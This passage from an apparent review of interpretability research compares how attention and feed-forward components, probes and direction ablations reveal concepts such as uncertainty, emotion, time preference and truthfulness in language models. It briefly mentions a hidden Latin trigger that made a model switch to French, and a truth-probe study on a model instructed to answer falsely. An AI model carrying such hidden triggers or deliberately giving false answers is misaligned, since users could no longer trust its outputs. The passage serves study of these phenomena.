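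Restoration can overstate a component's contribution, because the component's clean output also contains the results of earlier computation. Suppose that attention writes nothing in the corrupted version of the worked example, which leaves a score of 0.5. Restoring attention's clean output of 1 lets the feed-forward sublayer add 3, so the score returns to 4.5. Restoring only the feed-forward output of 3 recovers most of that score, raising it to 3.5, even though the sublayer could not have produced this output without attention. Restoring the sublayer's input and letting it run would test the sublayer itself.

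A replacement test can show what a necessary signal has to contain. After finding that removing the reference direction at layer 10 did damage, Tuomi moved the same amount of signal onto other directions. Moving it onto a random direction gave a KL divergence of 0.484, close to the 0.516 from removing the signal. Moving it onto the reference direction from layer 18, which has a cosine of 0.94 with the one at layer 10, reduced the divergence to 0.004. The model therefore needed the signal along roughly this direction, not just a stream of the right length.

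Another approach keeps a proposed set of components and ablates everything else. Gong and colleagues kept only certain attention heads, replaced the others with their average outputs, and checked whether removing the three main heads had the same effect as in the full model. With the original set, the effect differed by 0.474. Adding the eight heads that ranked highest as backups reduced the difference to 0.236, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.499. A simpler ranking, which used only the effects after removing the main heads, reduced it to 0.181, but its heads matched the known backups less well in a separate knockout. A set can therefore reproduce the model's response without containing the components that normally produce it.

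## Results for uncertainty, emotion and other concepts

Most of the component tests described so far concern stored facts. In GPT-2, recalling a fact depended mainly on early feed-forward sublayers at the subject, while in some Qwen models it also depended on early attention there. Results for other concepts vary too. Attention had the larger effects in studies of emotion recognition and time preference, while feed-forward sublayers had notable effects in studies of nonexistent entities and injected concepts. But these studies used different readouts and positions, so their results may differ for reasons unrelated to the concepts.

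### Uncertainty about an answer

When a language model answers a question, its activations may also contain an estimate of whether the answer is right. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, tested whether the same components produce the answer and the estimate. They used five datasets, most of which test factual recall, and eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

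The researchers ran the model 32 times on each question and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a logistic probe to predict this share from the last layer's output at the question's last token. If the model answers a question correctly 47 per cent of the time, the probe should output 0.47 for that question.

They zeroed one attention or feed-forward sublayer at a time, then measured the model's accuracy and the probe's average output. If the same sublayers support both, the two changes should match:

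fall in accuracy = |change in probe output|

The formula uses the absolute change because severe damage can raise the probe's output but rarely improves accuracy. Teplica and colleagues compared the formula's fit to the real results with its fit after randomly shuffling the results among sublayers. The formula fitted the real results better, at p < 0.05, in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

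The formula predicted the size of the changes less well. Its median R², the share of variance it explained, was 0.33, with values ranging from 0.93 for Llama 3 8B on one dataset to −0.81 for Llama 2 13B Chat on another. A negative R² means that predicting the average accuracy every time would have worked better. Yet even the combination with −0.81 beat the shuffled results at p < 0.0001. This is strong evidence that sublayers important for accuracy also tend to affect the probe, but it doesn't show that the two effects are equal.

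General damage could explain part of the match. Teplica and colleagues note that zeroing an early or late feed-forward sublayer sometimes severely harms a model's ability to produce coherent language, which could change both readouts at once. One of their results also suggests this. For Llama 2 13B on one set of science questions, the probe was almost useless for classifying individual questions, with a balanced accuracy of 50.1 per cent, where 50 is chance. But its average output followed accuracy closely across knockouts, and the formula had an R² of 0.84.

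They also applied COAR, the regression over random subsets, with 2,000 trials for each of 32 combinations. In each trial, every sublayer had a 20 per cent chance of being removed, so a trial removed about 13 of the 64 sublayers in a 32-layer model. One regression predicted accuracy and the other predicted the probe's output. Their coefficients were significantly correlated in 31 combinations, although one set explained only 6 to 53 per cent of the variance in the other. In all but one combination, the regression for accuracy explained at most 22 per cent of the variance between trials, so the coefficients are only a rough guide to what each sublayer does.

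Neither experiment shows whether uncertainty depends more on attention or on feed-forward sublayers. Teplica and colleagues shuffled the two types separately so that a general difference between them could not produce a good fit. This strengthens the evidence for shared components but does not show which type matters more. Comparing the average COAR coefficients of the two types, with a control for general damage, would be a first step.

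In a third experiment, the researchers zeroed the embeddings of a question's subject and restored internal states one at a time. They used the same 100 questions for all eight models, leaving out cases where the intact model gave the correct answer almost no probability. In 403 of the remaining 414 combinations of model and question, the effect of restoring a state on the probe predicted its effect on the correct answer's probability better than chance. But information about the answer and information about uncertainty often reached the last position through attention in different layers.

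The probability of the correct answer and the probe's output can move in opposite directions. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the token "Google" made the correct answer less likely but raised the probe's output. Teplica and colleagues often saw this when the answer appeared in the question, and suggest that the model may suppress words it could copy by mistake.

### Nonexistent entities

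*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* applied both the additive split and ablation to the same model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. For the split, the researchers used questions about 50 invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 real ones. The detection score is the projection of the last token's vector onto a direction that points towards cautious first words such as "Unfortunately" and away from confident ones such as "The". The researchers took this direction from the model's output map instead of training a probe.

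At the last layer, invented entities scored 49.8 higher on average than real ones. Feed-forward sublayers contributed 42.3 of this gap and attention 7.5, so the embedding contributed nothing. We would expect this if every prompt ends in the same token, because the embedding at that position is then always the same.

Layers 18 to 25 made nearly all of the feed-forward contribution, adding roughly 5 to 7 each. A trained probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. These results are compatible because a trained probe can use any direction, while the split counts only what sublayers write along one. The difference between the groups' mean activations gives a second direction, which also separated the groups almost perfectly but had a cosine of only 0.11 with the first. Splitting the gap along this second direction could give attention a different share. The late feed-forward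 sublayers may also look especially important because the first direction distinguishes between possible output words, and the model has to choose between those words at the end.

The results also depend on where the gap is measured. Gemma 2 normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the split uses the change in the stream. The paper also reports a gap of only about 0.01 at any single feed-forward output, which could not add up to 42.3 over 26 layers. The 0.01 figure may have been measured before normalisation, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

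For the ablation, the researchers zeroed attention outputs and counted how often the model refused to answer about invented entities and how often it answered correctly about real ones:

| Layers without attention | Refusals, invented entities (%) | Correct answers, real entities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 |
| 17 and 21 | 60 | 100 |
| 20–25 | 65 | 100 |
| 17–25 | 75 | 95 |
| 13–25 | 5 | 0 |

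Attention contributed only 15 per cent of the detection gap, but removing it from layer 13 onwards made the model's answers incoherent. The paper concludes that the model needs attention up to layer 16 to produce coherent text, but not from layer 17 onwards. Layers 13 to 16 may be essential, or the model may tolerate losing any nine attention sublayers but not thirteen. Removing attention from layers 13 to 16 alone would distinguish these explanations.

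The paper also calls the rise in refusals from 60 to 75 per cent an improvement in honesty. The 60 per cent baseline matches a set of 20 invented entities used elsewhere in the study. If the ablation used the same set, the rise is a difference of three questions, which is weak evidence.

The split and the ablation don't contradict each other, because the split concerns the detection score and the ablation concerns the model's replies. The study doesn't report the detection score after removing attention, so the gap might have shrunk even where the replies stayed the same. It also doesn't report an equivalent test that removes feed-forward sublayers. Attention's 15 per cent is only its direct contribution, and much of the feed-forward sublayers' output probably depends on information that attention supplied earlier.

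### Recognising an emotion

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* tested ten models from five families. Each model read short descriptions of events and chose the writer's emotion from 13 labels. The researchers analysed only descriptions for which the model's label matched the writer's, at least 2,700 for each model. They intervened mainly at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives the label.

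Probing identified a range of layers but did not distinguish between attention and feed-forward components. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, probe accuracy on the residual stream stopped rising around layer 10. Accuracy on feed-forward outputs was close to that on the residual stream, while accuracy on attention outputs was more scattered.

The researchers then copied attention or feed-forward outputs from a run on a description with one emotion into a run on a description with another, and counted how often the model switched to the first description's label. Copying attention outputs caused the most switches in the middle layers, around 9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B, while copying feed-forward outputs did so in slightly later layers. The pattern was similar across all ten models, which suggests that attention first collects emotional information from the text and feed-forward sublayers then process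 it. But the main comparison replaced five layers at a time, so the exact order is less certain.

Attention patterns in Llama 3.2 1B give some further support. Layer 9 was the first layer where the last token attended strongly to emotionally important words. In earlier layers, it attended mostly to words that reflect the prompt's structure.

The knockouts gave a clearer contrast between the types. At layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B, removing the attention output harmed recognition much more than removing the feed-forward output. This held whether the researchers replaced the output with zero or with a random vector of the same length, so a change in the length of the residual stream is unlikely to explain the damage. Above layer 10, removing attention had little effect, even when the researchers removed a layer's attention output at every position.

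The control experiment used the same patching on a task that had the same format but asked for the first word of each description. Attention in the final layers mattered most for that task, so this model does not always bring information to the last token in the middle layers.

Every prompt ends in "Answer:", so attention had to matter at the last token. The more informative result is that its effect is concentrated in a few layers. Feed-forward sublayers might still have added information about sadness at the word "died" before attention copied it to the last token. The researchers also tested several tokens near the end of the prompt, but this doesn't rule out that possibility.

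### Expressing an emotion

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied how models produce emotional text. They instructed Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B to reply to descriptions of everyday events with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. To find a direction for each emotion, they subtracted the average activation over all six emotions from that emotion's activation for the same event, then averaged the differences over many events. The emotion score is the projection of the last token's vector onto this direction, summed over all layers.

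They zeroed individual neurons and heads instead of whole sublayers. A neuron ranked highly if its activation was strong and its output pointed along the emotion's direction. To rank the heads, they zeroed each one and measured the drop in the score. They then removed the top-ranked components from every layer at once, using a separate set of events. The results for Qwen were:

| Removed from each layer | Change in score, ranked components | Change in score, random components |
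|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | −71 to −200 | −0.3 |
| 4 neurons | −131 to −260 | −0.4 |
| 512 neurons | −740 to −839 | −42 |
| 1 head | −62 to −153 | −129 |
| 4 heads | −241 to −355 | −210 |
| 8 heads | −434 to −562 | −323 |

The ranges cover the six emotions. The random control is convincing for neurons, because two ranked neurons per layer had hundreds of times the effect of two random ones.

The evidence for attention heads is much weaker. For five of the six emotions, removing one random head per layer lowered the score more than removing the top-ranked one. The effects of removing random heads were therefore not negligible, although Wang and colleagues describe the random interventions that way. Removing the eight top-ranked heads per layer lowered the score 1.3 to 1.7 times as much as removing eight random ones, so much of the drop may reflect general damage to the model.

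A second experiment gives stronger support for the ranking of the heads. Wang and colleagues added an emotion's typical activation pattern to selected heads without instructing the model to express that emotion. Using the top-ranked head in each layer raised Qwen's score by 17 to 112, depending on the emotion, compared with 1.2 for a random head. This shows that the selected heads can add the emotion to the residual stream, although it doesn't show that they are necessary for expressing it.

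Wang and colleagues also conclude that a few neurons dominate emotional expression. In Qwen, however, removing four neurons per layer lowered the score by only 18 to 33 per cent as much as removing 512 did. The first few neurons had large effects for their number, but removing more continued to lower the score.

We can't use these results to compare the two component types. A head is a much larger unit than a neuron, so removing one head is a bigger intervention than removing one neuron. The score also adds up projections from every layer. If an early component writes an emotion that stays in the residual stream for 20 layers, the score counts it about 20 times, which favours early components of either type.

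In Llama, Wang and colleagues combined the most important neurons and heads into a circuit for each emotion. The average overlap between circuits for different emotions was 0.056 for neurons and 0.454 for heads. They infer that feed-forward sublayers contain emotion-specific components, while attention provides shared routes. This fits attention's role in moving information, but a layer has far fewer heads than neurons, so heads would overlap more by chance. Some heads may also appear in several circuits because they matter for almost any reply.

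### Time preference

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied the preference for earlier or later rewards in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They asked Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, to choose between investments such as 20,000 dollars in six months and 500,000 dollars in ten years. Most prompts also gave a time horizon for judging the benefit.

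They took 71 pairs of prompts and replaced one component's output in one run with its output from the other. The readout was the difference between the scores of the two choices. The components with the largest effects were:

| Component | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| Attention, layer 24 | 0.56 |
| Attention, layer 21 | 0.31 |
| Feed-forward, layer 35 | 0.27 |
| Feed-forward, layer 31 | 0.24 |

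Rios-Sialer and colleagues state that attention in these two layers had two to three times the effect of any feed-forward sublayer. But by these figures, layer 24 had about twice the effect of the strongest feed-forward sublayer, and layer 21 had only a slightly larger effect than that sublayer. The value for layer 24 measures how much the choice changed when they inserted the other prompt's output into an intact run. In the reverse test, restoring the original output recovered only about 0.17, so attention in this layer was much closer to necessary than sufficient.

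The accuracy of a probe for short-term and long-term options peaked at 99.2 per cent on the residual stream at layer 26, two layers above the strongest attention effect. A peak in probe accuracy gives little evidence about which sublayer supplied the information.

The prompts may partly explain the importance of attention. Both prompts stated a time horizon in 57 of the 71 pairs, and neither did in 10. The patching experiment therefore mostly tests how a stated horizon affects the answer, and only attention can move that horizon to the position where the model answers.

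The model's choice is also an imperfect measure of time preference. In a related test, the time horizon ruled out the later reward, but the model still chose it in 47 to 53 per cent of cases, depending largely on the order of the options. A component that carries information about option order could therefore affect the patching readout without representing time.

Feed-forward sublayers played a larger role in a second task with the same model. The model classified goals such as "cook a warm dinner for the family" and "become a top chef in the city" as short-term or long-term. The researchers used 160 pairs of equal-length goals that contained no time words. Attention in layer 24 again had the largest effect of any attention sublayer, but feed-forward sublayers in layers 8 to 11 also stood out.

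The prompts don't include how long it takes to become a top chef, so the model must use knowledge from its weights. Early feed-forward sublayers may supply that knowledge, much as they do for facts. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two tasks used different prompts and readouts, but it does show that the important feed-forward layers can change with the task within the same model.

### Detecting an injected concept

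*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B, usually at layer 37 of 62, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Another language model judged whether the reply reported an injection and whether it named the right concept.

The paper reports that feed-forward sublayers around layer 43, about 70 per cent of the way through the network, are both necessary and sufficient for detecting an injected concept vector. Naming the concept relies on largely different mechanisms in later layers.

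The proposed detection mechanism has two stages. Features soon after the injection respond to the unusual activation and suppress later features that promote the answer "No". Removing the early features should make detection less likely, while removing the later ones should make it more likely. Knocking out a band that includes both could change detection only slightly, even though the model uses both stages.

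Injecting the concept directly into the stream also changes what the experiment can show about attention, because attention may play a smaller role than it does with an ordinary prompt.

The model could detect injections only after post-training. Before it, the model reported an injection in 42.3 per cent of control runs and in about 40 per cent of runs with a real one, so it could not tell them apart. The paper also found no sign of the two-stage mechanism in the base model. Results about a component can therefore differ between two versions of a model with the same architecture.

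### Is there a rule about component types?

The architecture implies that attention moves concepts, although it may move the information used to build a concept instead of the finished concept. That feed-forward sublayers create concepts doesn't follow from the architecture, and the strong effects of early attention in Qwen on facts about single-token subjects suggest that it is at best a tendency.

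The position of the intervention explains much of the apparent disagreement. Emotion recognition depended strongly on attention at the last token, but recognising sadness in "My dog died last week" also requires knowledge that the sentence doesn't state, which feed-forward sublayers could have supplied at earlier words. Results for facts show a similar division, with feed-forward sublayers important at the subject and attention at the end of the prompt.

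Differences in readout also make the studies hard to compare:

| Task | Main readout | Larger reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Trained probe and accuracy | No comparison of types |
| Nonexistent entities | Projection onto a direction from output words | Feed-forward, in the additive split |
| Recognising emotion | Emotion label | Attention at the last token |
| Expressing emotion | Projections summed over layers | No fair comparison of types |
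| Investment choice | Score difference between two options | Attention in layer 24 |
| Injected concept | Report of detection | Feed-forward |

The result for nonexistent entities is the hardest to compare with the others, because it measures direct contributions instead of the effect of removing a component. The results for emotion labels and investment choices come from interventions, but they measure the model's output, so a probe could still read the concept after the output changes.

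The emotion result was similar in ten models, so differences between models are a weaker explanation for it. They could matter more for time preference and injected concepts, where the component results come from one model each. Results for facts varied even within model families, which is a good reason not to generalise from one model.

A fairer comparison would keep the model, the prompts and the readout the same. For emotion recognition, one could train probes at the emotional words and at the last token, then remove each component type from the same bands of layers at each position. If feed-forward sublayers write sadness at "died" and attention copies it to the last token, removing the feed-forward outputs at "died" should lower both probe scores, while removing attention at the last token should lower only the last-token score. If attention instead copies the word's identity and later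 feed-forward sublayers compute the emotion from it, removing feed-forward outputs at the last token should cause the larger drop in the last-token score.

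## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A knockout that lowers a probe score shows which components the signal depended on, but not whether the model's output depends on that signal, because the probe isn't part of the model. In the film example, removing attention might erase negative sentiment at "was" and still leave "terrible" as the most likely next word, if later layers get the sentiment information from elsewhere. Testing for use requires measuring both the probe score and the output under the same intervention.

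Even if the probe score and the output both fall, losing the concept may not be why the output fell. The attention outputs that carried the sentiment also carried other information, such as grammar, and the output may have depended on that instead. The researcher can check by putting back only the concept. If the knockout lowered the score by 2.2, the researcher adds 2.2 × w to the stream above the band. If the output recovers, and an equally long vector in a random direction doesn't help, the output probably depends on the concept.

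### Concept-targeted attribution

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* measured both readouts for four concepts, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. Its method, concept-targeted attribution, replaces the feed-forward sublayers with transcoders. These are networks trained to reproduce the feed-forward outputs as sums of a few active features, each with its own direction. An attribution graph then shows how much each feature contributed to a chosen number, with attention weights and normalisation held fixed. That number is normally the next token's score, but the researchers built a second graph for each prompt for the probe score.

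Some features appeared only in the probe's graph, some only in the output's graph, and some in both. The researchers removed each set in turn, using 50 prompts per concept. The table gives the probe score after each removal, followed by the share of prompts whose most likely next token changed:

| Concept | Intact score | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
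|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28 (0%) | 101.82 (100%) | 36.50 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.31 | −12.11 (0%) | 28.70 (100%) | 0.57 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.44 | −16.39 (0%) | −20.91 (92%) | −11.24 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) | 2.93 (67%) |

Removing the probe-only features cut the toxicity score by 60 per cent without changing any next tokens. Removing the output-only features changed every next token but barely changed the score. This makes sense for a prompt that quotes a toxic message in a harassment report and continues "The platform", because the model can represent the toxicity and still predict a neutral word such as "removed".

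The separation is weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29 per cent and changed a quarter of the tokens, while removing the shared features lowered it by 93 per cent and changed two thirds. Much of the truthfulness signal therefore comes from features that also help choose the next token.

The paper's conclusion that representing a concept and generating text rely on non-overlapping circuits seems too strong. Even for toxicity, the shared features mattered as much to the score as the probe-only ones. The next token is also a narrow measure of whether the model uses a concept. Toxicity could change the probabilities without changing the most likely token, or affect what the model writes several words later.

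The design may also explain some of the contrast. A feature above the probe's layer can't affect the probe score, and the truthfulness probe is at layer 14 of 26. The output-only sets were also larger than the probe-only sets (about 347 features versus 190 for toxicity), so general damage may explain some of the changed tokens.

In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the toxicity result was similar, but removing the probe-only features for truthfulness had no effect. That probe was only 55.2 per cent accurate, so there was hardly any signal to remove. In both models, the experiment compares only feed-forward features and doesn't test which attention outputs the probe or the model's output depends on.

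### Amnesic probing and direction ablation

A more direct way to test whether a model uses a concept is to remove the concept. Elazar and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as amnesic probing. They erased a property from a model's activations and measured how its predictions changed. They found that a probe's accuracy for a property need not correlate with the property's importance for the task, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Decodability is Not Causality*.

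The simplest version is direction ablation. For a probe direction w of length one, it replaces the activation x with

x′ = x − (w · x) w

The new probe score is exactly zero. This differs from a sublayer knockout in several ways:

| | Sublayer knockout | Direction ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Removes | Everything that one component type wrote in a band | Everything along w, whichever component wrote it |
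| Leaves | The concept, if it came from another source | All other information, including copies of the concept in other directions |
| Tests | Where the signal came from | Whether later computation depends on this direction |

In the film example, w was (0.6, 0.8) and the stream was (4, 1.5) for the "hated" prompt and (2, −0.25) for the "loved" prompt. Direction ablation changes these vectors to (1.84, −1.38) and (1.4, −1.05), which both score zero on the original probe. But a new probe with the direction (0.8, −0.6) would score them 2.3 and 1.75, so it could still separate the prompts. This is why the probe needs to be refit after an ablation.

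Jiang gives an example in which deleting a single probe direction would wrongly suggest that a model doesn't use the information the probe reads. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02 per cent. That direction carried no more variance than a random one, so deleting it removed very little. When Jiang repeatedly trained a new probe and deleted its direction, the model lost nearly all its accuracy on the task.

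The two methods can be combined by removing only the part of each attention output that lies along w:

a′(l) = a(l) − (w · a(l)) w

If the model's output changes, that output depends on what attention wrote along the concept's direction. The test would miss a concept that a feed-forward sublayer builds from other information attention brought in, so the full attention knockout is still necessary.

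### A truth probe and the features behind it

Tiwari and colleagues tested a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features, and removed different sets of 16 features at layer 20. They also removed the whole probe direction:

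| Removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1 | |
| Features that contribute most to the score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Features ranked highly for both probe and output | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Features best aligned with the probe's direction | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Removing the best-aligned features moved the probe score three times as much as removing the features ranked highly for both, but changed only half as many answers. Alignment does not measure how active a feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by their actual contribution to the score, removing them had the largest effect on both the probe score and the answers. The probe therefore helped find features that affect the answer, but its weights alone identified them poorly.

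The model still answered with a valid "True" or "False" every time, so the changes don't reflect a general breakdown. In a test with 800 statements, removing features ranked highly for both changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so the features seem to supply evidence for answering "True". Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, so the removal didn't make the model honest.

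Removing the whole direction left about 82 per cent of answers unchanged, although the probe was almost perfect. The model may rely on other information for those answers, or on copies of the same information in other directions. One ablation at one layer can't distinguish these explanations.

### Readable quantities in bracket sequences

Small models trained on artificial tasks allow a stricter test, because the researcher knows which quantities the task requires. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket still open.

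Probes could also read the depth of nesting and, less accurately, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. In four harder versions of the task, the depth probe explained 71 to 89 per cent of the variance. Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions the probes used and measured accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart. Removing the depth direction had no effect. In the base model, removing eight distance directions lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5.

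Blocking a single attention edge reduced accuracy far more. In the harder versions, accuracy fell by 96.7 points when the model could not attend from the closing position to the matching opening bracket, compared with 1.4 points when a random edge was blocked. Restoring clean activations in a corrupted run brought back the right answer only from the second attention sublayer onwards, which suggests that the model retrieves the bracket in that sublayer.

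The model may still use the quantities the probes read. The probes read the output of the last layer, after attention has found the matching bracket, so an ablation at the same point would have come too late to affect the search. Another of the study's experiments supports this explanation. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe directions from the vectors that determine the attention scores, the weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89.

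Whether a model uses a quantity that a probe can read can also depend on the task. Choosing the type of a closing bracket doesn't require the depth, but determining whether the string has reached its maximum depth does. In Jiang's bracket task, the model had to output the depth itself, and deleting only the probe's direction reduced its accuracy by close to a third.

### Probes that succeed at every layer

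Some probes can't show where a model carries information because they succeed at every layer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, trained probes on Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, to distinguish navigation puzzles from logic puzzles. A probe on the full activation had an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers. They attribute this to vocabulary, since one task uses words such as "left" and "forward" and the other uses "True" and "and".

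A harder probing task avoids this shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues used only navigation puzzles and asked whether the route ended ahead of or behind its start, accuracy at layer 5 was 84.2 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Another option is to use a measure without a ceiling, such as the probe's margin, which measures how clearly the probe separates the classes. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) found that a model's median probe accuracy was 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the last, while the margin was still changing during training.

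Direction ablation did have different effects at different layers of Chameleon. Zhang and colleagues removed the direction that separates the average text embedding from the average image embedding, one layer at a time. Removing it at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points and raised logic accuracy by 5.6. Removing it at any of layers 0 to 4 lowered navigation accuracy by at most 6 points, and removing it at layer 20 had no effect.

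The ablation shows where the direction matters, but not necessarily where the model represents space. The navigation puzzles are yes-or-no questions about whether a route returns to its start, so random answers would be right about half the time. Chameleon's accuracy fell from 42.0 to 14.4 per cent after the ablation. Losing spatial information alone should move accuracy towards 50 per cent, so the ablation probably also disrupted how the model answered.

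In a separate run, the researchers removed the direction at layer 5, which lowered accuracy from 47.2 to 34.0 per cent, and added it back at layer 6, which raised accuracy to 42.0 per cent. But adding random directions of the same length recovered 6.8 points on average, almost as much as the 8.0 from the real one, so the recovery is not strong evidence that the model needs this particular direction.

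### Function vectors that steer without being readable

A signal can also affect the output even when a readout fails to detect it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which can steer a model towards a task, such as naming a country's capital, when added to the stream. Nadaf computed each vector by subtracting the average activation on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them.

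Nadaf compared this steering with vocabulary projection for 12 tasks in six models. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10 per cent, and decoding if the correct token was among the ten highest-ranked in more than 10 per cent of cases at some layer:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Decoding fails | 10 | 1 |

Naming capitals in Llama-3.1-8B was the clearest of the ten cases. Adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88.0 per cent accuracy, but the projection identified the correct token at most 5.6 per cent of the time at any layer.

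"Not decodable" here means not decodable by vocabulary projection, which isn't a trained linear probe. Nadaf also applied it to prompts without steering, where the model may not have been computing a capital as its output. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, including this one, after Nadaf corrected for memorisation with a control task.

Steering and the projection were also scored differently. Steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in a short generated text, up to five tokens for capitals, whereas the projection was checked only for the answer's first token. Even in steered runs, the projection gave the right capital in at most 7.8 per cent of cases. The answer may therefore often have started later in the text, which the projection didn't cover.

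The hidden Latin trigger that Kulumba and colleagues studied is a clearer example. The model switched to French even though probes for French mostly failed to detect the signal, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

### Localising a fact and editing it

Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that causal tracing, a method for locating the components that supply a fact, did not predict which layer was best to edit when changing that fact. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to guide such edits, in which they altered feed-forward weights so that the model gave a new answer.

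The two findings are compatible because restoring an old fact and inserting a new one are different interventions. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the score for "Paris" could change the answer without changing layer 15, since the residual stream would retain the new information. Causal tracing could correctly locate where the model recalls "Seattle", and layer 6 could still be a good place to edit.

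A successful edit doesn't show that the model normally uses the edited location. Jiang cites 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues in which intervening on a few directions changed the output as if a feature had changed, but did so through a normally dormant pathway.

Later studies found similar mismatches between other measurements. In every pretrained model that Jiang tested, probe accuracy peaked several layers above the point where ablation did the most damage. Zhang and colleagues found that removing a direction at layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points, but strengthening it or adding more of it there changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. They suggest that the model may already use this signal close to its limit.

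Localisation can still help. Scherbakov and colleagues successfully used their write decomposition to choose where to steer. They measured and steered with the same concept vector, whereas causal tracing restores an old activation and a factual edit changes weights to produce a new answer. The safest way to choose a layer for an edit is to try the same edit at several layers and compare the results.
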